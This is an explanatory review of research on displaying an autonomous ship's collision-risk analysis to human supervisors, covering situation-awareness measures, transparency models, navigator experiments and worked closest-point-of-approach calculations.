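# Showing operators an autonomous system's risk analysis: effects on situation awareness and time

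## Supervising an autonomous system: what is shown and what is measured

An autonomous ship, car or aircraft does part of the work that a crew or driver used to do. It detects the objects around it, works out which are dangerous, picks a course and steers. Someone usually remains responsible for it, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes this as a person monitoring the system's actions, getting feedback from it and giving it commands for what to do next. This person, the supervisor, may never touch the controls on an ordinary day, but has to be able to approve, correct or take over what the system does.

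How much the supervisor knows depends heavily on the interface. After detecting another vessel and before turning away from it, a ship's software assesses which objects threaten the ship, how seriously, and what room the ship has to avoid them. A designer can show this risk analysis on the supervisor's screen or show only the resulting manoeuvre. Researchers call a system more transparent the more of its inputs, analysis, decisions and plans it shows. Extra transparency gives the supervisor more information but also more to read. Researchers have tried to find out how much understanding it adds and how many seconds it takes, in studies of ship navigators, pilots, power-plant crews, drivers and the operators of uninhabited vehicles.

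### Why watching is harder than doing

Bhaskara argued in 2017 that a person should stay involved because software is less flexible than people at reading intentions, implications and ethical responsibilities. Machines have improved a good deal since then, but better software does not end legal responsibility. Shipping is a good example because its rules are new. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030.

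A human master, on board or ashore, stays responsible for the ship throughout. Remote operators run some or all of a ship's functions from a centre elsewhere. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), they should hold qualifications no lower than those required by the international convention on seafarers' training. They should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate and override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness.

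Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguished remote control from such a centre, where the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, where the operator monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. Some supervisors evaluate the incoming information and decide whether to step in, while others stand by until the system requests help. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) expects a shift towards supervision, with people watching the automation and acting in malfunctions and emergencies.

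A person who steers a ship by hand learns the situation as a by-product, because turning the ship means looking where it is going and feeling how it responds. A supervisor of an autonomous ship has to gather the same knowledge on purpose, during hours when nothing seems to call for it. Distance makes this harder. Lynch, in a doctoral thesis on decision-making at remote control centres, pointed out that operators ashore lack the physical cues they would have had on board and so depend more on the technology.

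The need for monitoring also grows as the automation takes on more. Bhaskara noted that armed forces want one operator to supervise several vehicles, which divides the operator's attention. The likely results, according to Bhaskara, are that the operator loses track of the situation, relies too heavily on the system, or loses the skill to do the job by hand. These problems make each other worse. The system hands over the cases it cannot manage, so the operator faces the hardest situations with little recent practice. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human control actions cluster at handovers and in emergencies.

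Even operators who pay close attention often cannot see why a system chose what it did. Some then distrust it when it is right. Others accept its advice when it is wrong, an error researchers call automation bias. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) presents transparency as a remedy for both errors, on the grounds that a supervisor who can see why a system made a decision can tell whether the decision is good.

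### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is the understanding of a situation that a supervisor may lose. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. This division is still used, and IMO's code defines the term in the same three parts.

For example, a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and a second ship, 4.4 nautical miles away on its starboard (right-hand) bow, is heading west at the same speed. A supervisor who has noticed the second ship and can give its position, course and speed has level 1 SA. Over the next seven and a half minutes, the distance roughly halves, but the second ship's compass bearing changes only from 43 to 41 degrees. A supervisor with level 2 SA understands that a nearly steady bearing at a shrinking distance means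 a risk of collision, and that the first ship must give way because the other is to starboard. A supervisor with level 3 SA foresees that, if neither ship changes course or speed, they will pass about 260 metres apart fifteen and a half minutes after the start, and that an early turn to starboard would take the first ship behind the second.

The 260 metres is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance two craft will reach if both keep their present course and speed. Let r be the second ship's position relative to the first and v its relative velocity. The distance is smallest at time t = −(r·v)/(v·v), and the CPA is the length of r + vt. Here r is 3.0 nautical miles east and 3.2 north, and v is 12 knots west and 12 knots south, so t is 74.4/288 of an hour and the CPA is 0.14 nautical miles. Software can repeat this calculation for every vessel in range many times a minute.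 A supervisor without the result on screen has to estimate it from the radar picture.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports the objection that Endsley's levels oversimplify processes that run together, and a rival view that SA belongs to the whole arrangement of people and instruments rather than to one person. The levels are still useful here because experimenters often write their test questions level by level.

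### Where the risk analysis sits

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The same four functions appear in IMO's definition of a control action, and the ship display in the next section builds on them.

The risk analysis is the second stage. An interface that omits it can still show the system's input (the radar picture) and output (the planned track), but the supervisor has to reconstruct the analysis.

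Many of the military experiments use a different scheme, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It sorts the information on a display into three levels. SAT 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. SAT 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. SAT 3 adds predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about the predictions. Chen's group modelled these on Endsley's levels, so SAT 1 should help a person perceive the situation, SAT 2 understand it and SAT 3 foresee how it will develop.

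The four stages and the SAT levels cut the same material along different lines. In the crossing situation they match up roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens on the ship | Where the SAT model puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Radar and cameras detect the second ship | SAT 1 (current state) |
| Analysis | Software computes the CPA and marks the second ship as a danger | SAT 2 (reasoning), with the forecast itself in SAT 3 |
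| Decision | Software selects a turn to starboard | SAT 1 for the plan, SAT 2 for the reasons |
| Action | The rudder moves and the ship turns | SAT 1 for the turn, SAT 3 for its expected result |

The risk analysis does not fit a single level of the SAT model, because a CPA is both part of the system's reasoning and a prediction. In an experiment that compares a SAT 1 display with a SAT 1+2 display, the second display may add reasons for a plan without forecasting where other traffic will go, so the result may not apply to a ship's collision display.

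The SAT levels are also easy to confuse with the SA levels because their names and numbers are so similar. SAT levels describe the information on a screen, while SA levels describe a person's understanding of the situation. Endsley's SA levels build on one another, but a designer can show SAT 3 information without SAT 2. A practised navigator may foresee a near miss from a radar picture alone, while a tired one may read a displayed CPA aloud without knowing which ship it refers to.

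IMO's code leaves the design question mostly open. Operators should, under the code, have access to whatever a navigation system has gathered and analysed, but only "as necessary". A permanent panel would satisfy that wording, and arguably so would a menu that operators rarely open.

### Tests of situation awareness

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions, then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation at that moment. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a test of this kind in which participants did several simulated tasks at once, including managing fuel tanks and pumps. After each trial they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each SA level, which the experimenters drew at random from a bank of 91. A level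 1 question might be whether a certain pump was on. A level 2 question might be whether the fuel in a certain tank was rising or falling, which requires knowing the state of every pump connected to the tank and understanding how the flows combine. Guessing alone would score about nine out of 18, so a display's benefit could show up only in the upper half of the scale.

Participants cannot prepare for the questions, which *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) considers an advantage because it keeps them from paying special attention to whatever the test covers. But *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) argues that freezing intrudes on the task and is hard to do in real-world exercises. Blank screens could also turn the exercise into a memory test, though Endsley (2021),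 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

Self-ratings are cheaper. The usual one is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a set of ten questions that people answer about themselves after a trial. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

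SART = U − (D − S)

A SART score is U − (D − S), where U is the person's rated understanding of the situation, D is the demand on their attention, and S is the attention they had available, including alertness and spare capacity. Only U concerns what the person knows. Suppose one supervisor has U = 15, D = 12 and S = 18, for a score of 21. A second reports less understanding but also less demand, with U = 12, D = 7 and S = 18, and scores 23. A display that only makes a task feel calmer can therefore raise the score, so a higher score is weak evidence of better understanding. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most comparisons of SART with question-based tests found no significant correlation, and that SART scores do correlate with workload.

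Researchers measure workload with a separate questionnaire, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Experiments on transparency often include it because a more detailed display might tire people even if it does not slow them down.

Unlike SAGAT and SART, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses timed probes. The experimenter asks one question at a time while the simulation runs and the displays stay visible, then records whether the answer was correct and how long it took. A fast correct answer counts as good SA. The method assumes that a competent supervisor need not memorise everything if they know where to look. Someone who already knows the answer gives it at once, someone who knows where to find it needs a moment, and someone who has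 lost track of the situation has to search. Because the measure includes time, a display that is slower to search can lower the score of someone who ends up understanding the situation better, and a well-arranged display can raise the score of someone who has learned nothing new.

On the available evidence, SAGAT measures SA better than SPAM does. Endsley counted how often each test detected a difference in SA that experimenters expected from theory. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, while SPAM did so in 64%. Six of 15 SPAM studies found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload, compared with none of 11 SAGAT studies. Endsley devised SAGAT, which is a reason for some caution. The count also treats every expected difference as real. If a transparent display was expected to improve SA but had no effect, a SAGAT study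 that correctly found no difference would be counted as a failure of the test.

### Three kinds of time

"Slower" can refer to at least three intervals. Time to comprehend is how long a person studies a display before saying they understand what the system is doing. Decision time is how long they take to accept or reject what the system proposes. Takeover time is how long they take to gain control after the system requests help or a hazard appears. In cars, the time available for a takeover is limited, as the section on road vehicles discusses.

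Showing more information on a screen tends to lengthen time to comprehend because there is more to read. The measure also depends on how much each person thinks they need to understand before reporting that they do. A supervisor who sees only an arrow for the planned turn may report understanding after a few seconds, having understood only that the ship is about to turn. One who also sees the closest points of approach (CPAs) and the blocked headings has more to understand, so the two times don't really measure the same task.

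Decision time has no such built-in tendency. To approve a turn responsibly, a supervisor needs to know whether it clears the other traffic. If the screen shows only the turn, the supervisor has to estimate this. If the screen also shows the analysis, the supervisor can check it instead, which may be quicker. It may also be slower if the analysis raises doubts that a bare recommendation would not have raised, but that delay could be worthwhile. Supervisors can also skip the estimate and approve the turn on trust. A transparent display will look slow by comparison, and a display that encourages unchecked approval will look better than it is.

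Takeover time depends heavily on what happened before timing began. If a supervisor spends 20 seconds on a full display instead of 12 on a sparse one, then takes over five minutes later in six seconds instead of ten, time to comprehend has gone up and takeover time has gone down for the same person. Under IMO's code, which makes a similar distinction, the means of overriding a navigation system should allow an operator to take control immediately, and the operator should have ample time to build SA. A switch can meet the requirement for immediate control without improving the operator's understanding.

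### Two claims

Supervisors who see the risk analysis may have better situation awareness (SA) than those who do not, and they may also take longer. People often describe this as a trade-off, but either effect can occur without the other. An analysis that replaces mental arithmetic could improve SA and save time. A cluttered one could slow supervisors down without improving SA, and one that they ignore would change neither.

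Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a more transparent system slows operators' decisions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* contrasts two studies. In one, by Tove Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets more accurately with a more transparent system but decided more slowly and reported more workload. In the other, by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, performance rose without slower decisions or higher reported workload. The paper reports gains from both studies in task performance, not in situation awareness, which is only moderately related to performance according to *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies.

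To show a trade-off between SA and time, an experiment has to measure the two separately, in the same people doing the same task. Timed probes alone cannot do this because they score a slow answer as poor SA. A supervisor who understood more but took longer might score no better than before.

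## Thirty-four navigators reading a ship's collision analysis

Koen van de Merwe, of the ship-classification company DNV, and colleagues in Norway measured SA and time separately in ship navigators. They designed a display that shows a collision-avoidance system's workings in layers, then had 34 navigators interpret traffic situations with different amounts of that information on the screen.

### Starting from the decision

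The design began on ships' bridges, where the group observed and interviewed 11 navigators to work out what information a supervisor would need, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The resulting list did not settle how much to show at once. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) write that showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, while single items would not give the full picture.

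The group's companion paper, *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), describes sorting the list by the four-stage model of acquisition, analysis, decision and action. Van de Merwe's *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) lists what each stage produces in collision avoidance: detected objects, a "risk picture", planned actions and their execution.

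The group's display reverses the software's order, which starts with the detected objects, because the group reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The screen should therefore show at least the planned manoeuvre. A supervisor who wants to know why the system chose it can go back to the analysis, and from there to the data. Action has no layer of its own because that stage involves only execution, not information processing.

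The group offers this design argument only as a plausible starting point. One weakness is that the safety of a planned track depends on the movements of other vessels, which the track doesn't show. Another is that the supervisor has to notice when a plan deserves a closer look, and may not do so when a turn looks sensible but rests on a faulty analysis.

### Three layers on a radar screen

The layers sit on top of a radar picture centred on "own ship", the navigators' term for the ship they are responsible for. In the group's illustration, another ship approaches head-on.

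The decision layer shows own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW", for "give way", appear beside the ship, and a panel on the left lists its current and next actions, including speed. A supervisor can see from this that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard to give way.

Even this much information lets a navigator check the turn against the collision regulations, which the US government reprints in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026). When two power-driven ships meet head-on, each must turn to starboard, so the direction is right. The change of course must also be large enough for the other ship to notice readily, by eye or on radar, and a navigator might reasonably ask whether 12 degrees is enough.

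The analysis layer turns the ship on a collision course red because its predicted CPA is below the permitted minimum, and a second ship orange because it matters to the avoidance manoeuvre. Codes beside the ships give the type of conflict and the type of vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. An indicator around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes. Tables at the side give more data on the other ships and the factors behind the system's choice of a safe speed.

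The input layer puts a green circle around every target the software has detected, adds a first classification of each, and lists the state of the sensors. The radar picture already shows the ships, but the circles help the supervisor distinguish a failure to detect a ship from an error in assessing its risk. Without them, a supervisor who sees a small boat on the radar with no red or orange mark cannot tell whether the software classified it as harmless or never detected it.

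### What the analysis spares the navigator

To decide whether there is a risk of collision, a ship's officer needs to know when each other vessel will reach its closest point of approach (CPA) and how far away it will be. The officer then weighs this against the other ships' courses and speeds and how the officer's own ship handles, as *CPA Calculation Method Based on AIS Position Prediction* describes.

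Own ship is heading north at 12 knots. A target 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it is heading west at 10 knots. With east first and north second, the target's relative position is r = (4, 4). Its relative velocity is its own velocity minus own ship's, so v = (−10, 0) − (0, 12) = (−10, −12). The squared distance after t hours is |r + vt|², which is smallest where its derivative, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero. Solving for t gives the formula introduced earlier for the time to the CPA:

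t = −(r·v)/|v|² = 88/244 = 0.361 hours, or about 21.6 minutes

At that moment the target's relative position, r + vt, is (0.39, −0.33), and the distance is √(0.39² + 0.33²), or about 0.51 nautical miles.

The side on which own ship passes matters as much as the distance. When the ships are closest, the target is east and south of own ship, so own ship has already crossed in front of it. Own ship reaches the point where the tracks cross after 20 minutes, and the target after 24. Under NOAA's text of Rule 15, the ship that must give way in a crossing should also avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. Own ship is therefore on course to pass on the wrong side of the target, within about 950 metres of it.

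Turning to starboard is the natural remedy, but a small turn makes things worse. The table shows the CPA for four choices, assuming own ship turns at once and keeps its speed.

| Turn to starboard | CPA (nautical miles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | Own ship crosses ahead of the target |
| 9 degrees | less than 0.01 | Collision |
| 12 degrees | 0.18 | Own ship passes close behind the target |
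| 30 degrees | 1.18 | Own ship passes well behind the target |

A planned track alone does not show this. The tracks for 9 and 12 degrees would look almost the same on the screen, and neither would look obviously worse than continuing straight ahead.

Suppose there is also a slow ship 2 nautical miles east and 2 north of own ship, heading north at 5 knots. Own ship will overtake it at a comfortable 2 nautical miles if it holds its course, but turning 30 degrees to starboard to avoid the first target reduces the CPA with the slow ship to 0.15 nautical miles. The orange mark lets a supervisor see that the software has taken into account a ship that is dangerous only because of the manoeuvre.

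With ten ships in range and five possible turns, there are 50 CPAs to consider, and they change whenever a ship alters course or speed. Ordinary radar plotting aids already calculate each tracked ship's CPA on the present course, so navigators do not work these out by hand. The analysis layer adds to this by ranking the ships, linking the danger to the planned turn, and showing where own ship can go.

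### How software picks the red ship

The ranking is less objective than a red symbol suggests. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a deliberately simple collision-avoidance system that they built to test. It treats another ship as a threat if the two are closing, the CPA will occur within a set look-ahead time, and the distance at the CPA is below a set radius. If several ships qualify, it gives each a score:

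risk = a/t + b/d + c·s

Here t is the time to the CPA, d is the distance at the CPA, s is the speed at which the ships approach each other, and a, b and c are weights that the designers choose. Changing the weights can change which ship ranks first.

The system responds to the ship with the highest score by going to half throttle and turning a fixed angle to starboard. It can respond to only one ship at a time, and Sitorus and colleagues exploit this weakness in their tests. In the example above, such a system with a radius of 1 nautical mile would ignore the slow ship, because its CPA on the present course is 2 nautical miles, and then turn towards that ship. A supervisor who saw only the planned track would have to spot the problem unaided. With the analysis layer, the supervisor would see a red mark on the crossing ship and no mark on the slow ship close to the planned track, which is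 at least a reason to look again.

The thresholds also affect when a warning appears. With a look-ahead time of 15 minutes, the crossing ship would stay unmarked for more than six minutes, even though its course would not change in that time, so a supervisor who assumed an unmarked ship was safe would be wrong.

The results also depend on accurate data. If the system records the crossing ship's speed as 10 knots when it is really 12, the screen shows a half-mile miss when the true CPA is zero and the ships are on course to collide. This is a good argument for giving supervisors some access to the state of the sensors.

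### Building and checking the situations

To test the display, Van de Merwe and colleagues needed traffic situations that navigators would find believable and could not memorise. A navy-certified navigator with five years' experience built 70 of them in a desktop simulator. The researchers varied six things: the type of conflict, whether own ship had to give way or hold its course, whether the other ship could manoeuvre freely, the amount of traffic, whether land was nearby, and how complex own ship's avoidance manoeuvre was.

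Complexity referred only to whether obstacles, such as a buoy or other ships, ruled out some of own ship's turns. They did in 35 of the 70 situations (high complexity), while in the other 35 own ship could turn in any direction (low complexity). Twelve of the 70 had no collision risk, so navigators could not safely assume that every situation contained a dangerous ship.

Two independent navigators, with five and eight years' experience, reviewed the situations in a day-and-a-half workshop. For each one, they said whether own ship was in a collision situation, what type it was, and whether own ship should give way. They also rated its realism, complexity and likelihood on seven-point scales. The researchers compared the answers with what each situation was meant to show, discussed the discrepancies and revised the set.

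A second workshop tested the layers. Two navigators, one with five years' experience and one with 19, talked through five of the situations with the display overlaid. They had to explain how the system would resolve the conflict, not how they would have done it themselves. The group used the navigators' comments to make a final revision.

These checks make it likely that the situations were realistic and the symbols readable, though so few reviewers could easily have missed something. To keep the situations comparable, the group also left out conflicts with more than one ship, the need to avoid running aground, bad weather and technical failures. None of the six criteria concerned whether the software was right.

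### What the navigators understood, and how long they took

The group published the experiment in 2024 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The 34 navigators acted as supervisors and interpreted 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency.

The navigators' situation awareness (SA) rose with transparency, without an increase in mental workload. They took longer to understand a situation when the display showed the system's reasoning. More complex situations lowered SA, raised workload and took longer to understand. Transparency offset the effect of complexity on level 2 SA (comprehension).

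The summary in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* lists effects on SA and task performance but none on workload. "Task performance" appears to mean the time the navigators took, which got longer. The summary gives no times or effect sizes, a serious gap for anyone designing a control centre, because a two-second delay would call for a different display than a thirty-second one.

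Still, the same navigators both understood more and took longer, consistent with the supposed trade-off. They took longer when the display included the system's reasoning, which contains the risk analysis. They presumably spent some of the extra time reading and may have spent some checking the planned turn against the analysis, but the total time does not show how much went to each.

The null result for workload is more convincing because the same navigators reported more workload in complex situations, so the measure could detect a difference of that size. The result also agrees with the group's review of earlier studies. But the navigators chose when to say they had understood, so they could handle extra information by taking more time. Under a deadline, the same information might have raised their workload, or they might have left some of it unread.

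The design plausibly explains the offset in level 2 SA. A situation counted as complex when obstacles limited where own ship could turn, and the analysis layer displays those limits. A navigator without it has to work out the blocked headings from the radar. If this explanation is right, the benefit may not carry over to situations that are difficult for other reasons, such as a ship that behaves unpredictably or two conflicts at once.

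A supervisor has to understand both the traffic and the software, but a higher SA score does not show how a navigator reached an answer. Someone who reports that the head-on ship is the greatest danger may have worked this out from the radar or read it off a red symbol. Both methods give the right answer when the software is correct. If the software had marked the wrong ship, a navigator who relied on the symbol would have been wrong too, and a display that raised SA in the experiment could have lowered it. The situations were not designed to test for this kind of automation bias.

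### From prepared situations to a live watch

Prepared situations let every navigator face the same traffic, so differences in their answers are easier to trace to the display. They are also a fair first test, because navigators who cannot follow a display with as much time as they want are unlikely to follow it when the ships are moving and an alarm is sounding.

The results are less informative about how much the delay matters. In the crossing example, the ships start 5.7 nautical miles apart and close at about a quarter of a nautical mile per minute. If reading the analysis took an extra 20 seconds, the ships would come about 160 metres closer. That delay hardly matters for a supervisor who starts reading 21 minutes before the CPA, but 20 seconds is a sixth of the time available to one whom the system alerts two minutes before.

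Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, did put supervisors under time pressure. Gamers and navigators watched simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised either one vessel or three, and had a critical window of 20 or 60 seconds. Performance fell when time was short, when participants supervised three vessels, and when decision support was unavailable. The longer watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring about experiments without a watch period, although half an hour is short compared with a working shift.

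A live supervisor might also need less time than the navigators did, because someone who has followed the traffic for an hour already knows most of what is on the screen and only has to take in what has changed. The time needed to understand a prepared situation is a better guide to how long a supervisor would need after attending to another ship and not following this one. That could happen often in a control centre where one person watches several ships.

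The largest gap in the experiment is that it does not show whether navigators who understood more would have stepped in at the right moments and left the ship alone at others. They only had to interpret what the system was doing. Van de Merwe notes that transparency has a limited effect if the supervisor has no means of control. Even a supervisor who can take control must understand the situation before the last safe moment to turn for that understanding to help.

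## Later ship studies: a bridge simulator and comparisons between manoeuvres

Van de Merwe's navigators interpreted what the software was doing but did not have to act on it. Andreas Madsen, a deck officer who now teaches and does research in Norway, and his colleagues put people on a simulated bridge where they could take over the ship. Their first display showed almost none of the system's reasoning, so it gives some idea of what supervisors lack when they can't see that reasoning.

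### A suggested route and nothing else

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) had seven final-year deck-officer students act as supervisors ashore. Each student supervised eight ships and knew their positions, but not what traffic each one faced. When a ship needed a decision, a red flag appeared and the student went to its bridge, a full simulator with a 120-degree view, radar, rudder and engine controls, and two electronic charts. A dotted red line on one chart showed the system's suggested route. The student had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre, and the autopilot would follow the line unless the student intervened.

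An experienced navigator had chosen the routes for all eight scenarios, and no collision-avoidance software was running. The scenarios came from real traffic around a ferry crossing in a fjord in western Norway. Four of the routes were poorer than they could have been, though none led to a collision. A student who approved every route, or overrode every route, would therefore have made the wrong choice in half the scenarios.

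Afterwards the students marked their opinions on a line, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. On average they rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87, the ease of understanding how it reached its suggestions at 59, and their understanding of how it built its picture of the traffic at 40. Their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions averaged 44, with individual answers ranging from 16 to 75. Madsen and colleagues thought this average surprisingly high given that half the routes were poor.

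A score of 59 is also fairly high for a display that explains nothing. The students said they could largely understand the encounters without an explanation, because they could look at the traffic, think of the collision regulations, and see why the route went where it did. Five of the seven said this became much harder when the system was taking more than one ship into account. Almost all of them brought up the same scenario, in which two ships approached from starboard. They expected the route to turn to port and pass ahead of both, but it passed behind the first ship and only then turned to port, to leave more room for the second.

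An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Own ship is heading north at 12 knots. Ship A is 1 nautical mile east and 1.5 north, ship B is 4 east and 3 north, and both are heading west at 12 knots. The suggested route continues north for eight minutes and then turns 30 degrees to port. On the chart this line crosses the paths of both ships, and someone who pictures them where they are now will see own ship cutting in front of both. But ship A crosses own ship's path after five minutes, two and a half minutes before own ship gets there. The turn to port then raises the CPA with ship B from about 0.7 to 1.4 nautical miles. All of this depends on timing, which a plain line does not show.

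All seven students asked for a "trial function" that would fast-forward the encounter and show how it turned out. Another proposal was to show two animations side by side, one with the suggested manoeuvre and one with no action. Three students wanted the system to mark the ships it had taken into account, and four wanted to know which regulations it had applied and why. Two wanted it to list several possible actions in order of priority.

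In *A simulator-based approach for testing and assessing human supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Brandsæter and Madsen (2024) examined whether navigators intervened in the right scenarios, which the ratings do not show. They used 56 simulator runs by seven navigators in eight scenarios, probably the same runs that produced the ratings. The navigators supervised well in simple traffic, where the system's decisions were easy to interpret. In complex traffic they were worse at intervening when, and only when, they needed to, and some did much worse than others. Performance therefore fell where the students had said the route was hard to read. This shows there was room for improvement in complex traffic, but not that an explanation would have helped, since such traffic is harder to judge anyway.

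### Layers for three levels of awareness

Madsen and Kim (2024) argued in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* that a supervisor needs to see the system's reasoning and have an easy way to carry out a different decision. The group's next display focused on the reasoning. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) developed a set of transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations, with each layer showing a different aspect of the operation.

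Van de Merwe was one of the co-authors, but these layers are organised differently from those in the display that the 34 navigators read. That display followed the software's stages of work. The examples in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a set of slides from a talk, follow Endsley's three SA levels, so they start from the person's understanding. This can put the same item in a different layer. The CPA was part of the analysis layer in the earlier display, but it would come under level 3 in a design of this kind because it is a forecast. So would a simulation of the next ten minutes, which is more or less what the seven students had asked for.

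Nautical students and licensed navigators tried the layers in a simulator. Madsen and colleagues tested the participants' SA with SAGAT and measured their satisfaction with the display. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3. However, the layers did not raise SA evenly across the three levels, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

The preference alone would be weak evidence, because people can like a display that doesn't help them. But Madsen also lists "Improved SA level 3" and better performance among the main results of the work, and calls the system's projection the most important thing to show. Although these are slide headlines without supporting figures, they suggest that the preference and the test scores agree at level 3, and that the unevenness is mostly at the lower levels.

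An improvement at level 3 alone would be slightly odd, because a person who foresees more should normally also have perceived and understood more. One explanation is that participants could already get what they needed for level 1 from the radar and the chart, which left little room for improvement. Another is that they read the forecast off the screen without working out who had to give way, much as van de Merwe's navigators could have read the danger off a red symbol.

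The same habit might explain the passive decisions. A supervisor who has to predict the outcome unaided will at least form an opinion about what the ship should do, while one who watches a finished prediction can simply let it happen. Leaving the ship alone is correct when the plan is good, and Madsen's slides list refraining from intervention among the topics of the work. Researchers can test whether people are too passive by mixing good and poor suggestions, as in the 2023 trial, and counting how often people let the poor ones through.

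The result is less favourable than van de Merwe's, where SA rose with transparency. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but one plausible reason is that van de Merwe's 34 navigators could study each prepared situation until they felt they understood it, whereas people on a simulated bridge must look after a moving ship and may not read every layer. Madsen and colleagues concluded that designers have to balance how much information they present against how much users can take in.

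### One reason at a time

One way to show operators less information is to include only the part of the analysis that determined the choice of manoeuvre. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that sets the chosen manoeuvre beside an alternative and gives a single reason for preferring the chosen one. This is a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this rather than that?" Someone who asks why a ship is turning to starboard often has another move in mind, such as slowing down, and wants to know what is wrong with it. That answer would be hard to find in a complete list of causes.

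The method relies on how the planner chooses a manoeuvre. The planner, whose basic design Tor Arne Johansen and colleagues published in 2016, simulates a set of candidate manoeuvres, each a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise hold. For each candidate it adds up seven penalties: one for collision risk, two related to the collision regulations, two that grow with the departure from the autopilot's course and speed, and two that grow with any change from the ship's previous course and speed. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total, follows it for five seconds and then repeats the calculation.

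Call the chosen manoeuvre A and the alternative B, and write fᵢ(A) for the i-th cost of A. The advantage of A on that cost is

gᵢ = fᵢ(B) − fᵢ(A)

The seven advantages add up to the difference between the two totals, which cannot be negative because A has the lowest total. So unless A and B tie on every cost, A must be better on at least one. The display shows the name of the cost with the largest gᵢ.

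The software translates collision risk into the CPA, a breach of the regulations into the rule number, and a departure from the planned course into its size, then puts the result into a ready-made sentence. It does not show the cost itself, since a figure like 35 would mean nothing to a navigator.

The choice of B matters because navigators learn little from a comparison with a manoeuvre they would never have considered. The software therefore starts from a description that a navigator might use: a turn to port, a turn to starboard, a lower speed, or a course closer to or farther from the original route. It then picks as B the candidate with the lowest total cost among those that fit the description. It also makes a comparison with the original route.

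This example uses the crossing from the previous section, with only the one target approaching from starboard. The planner chooses a turn of 30 degrees to starboard. A supervisor might wonder whether a smaller turn would do, so the description is "closer to the original route", and the lowest-cost candidate that fits it is a turn of 15 degrees. The CPAs in the table are correct for this encounter, but the costs are invented.

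| | 30° to starboard (chosen) | 15° to starboard (alternative) | Original route |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA (nautical miles) | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Cost of collision risk | 5 | 40 | 28 |
| Cost of breaking the regulations | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Cost of leaving the planned course | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of changing course | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Other three costs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 49 | 53 |

Compared with the 15-degree turn, the chosen manoeuvre has a collision risk cost that is 35 lower, an equal cost for the regulations, and a combined total for the two course costs that is 9 higher. Collision risk is the only cost that is lower for the chosen manoeuvre, so the display would show that it keeps the target 1.18 nautical miles away and the smaller turn only 0.35, distances a navigator can check against the radar.

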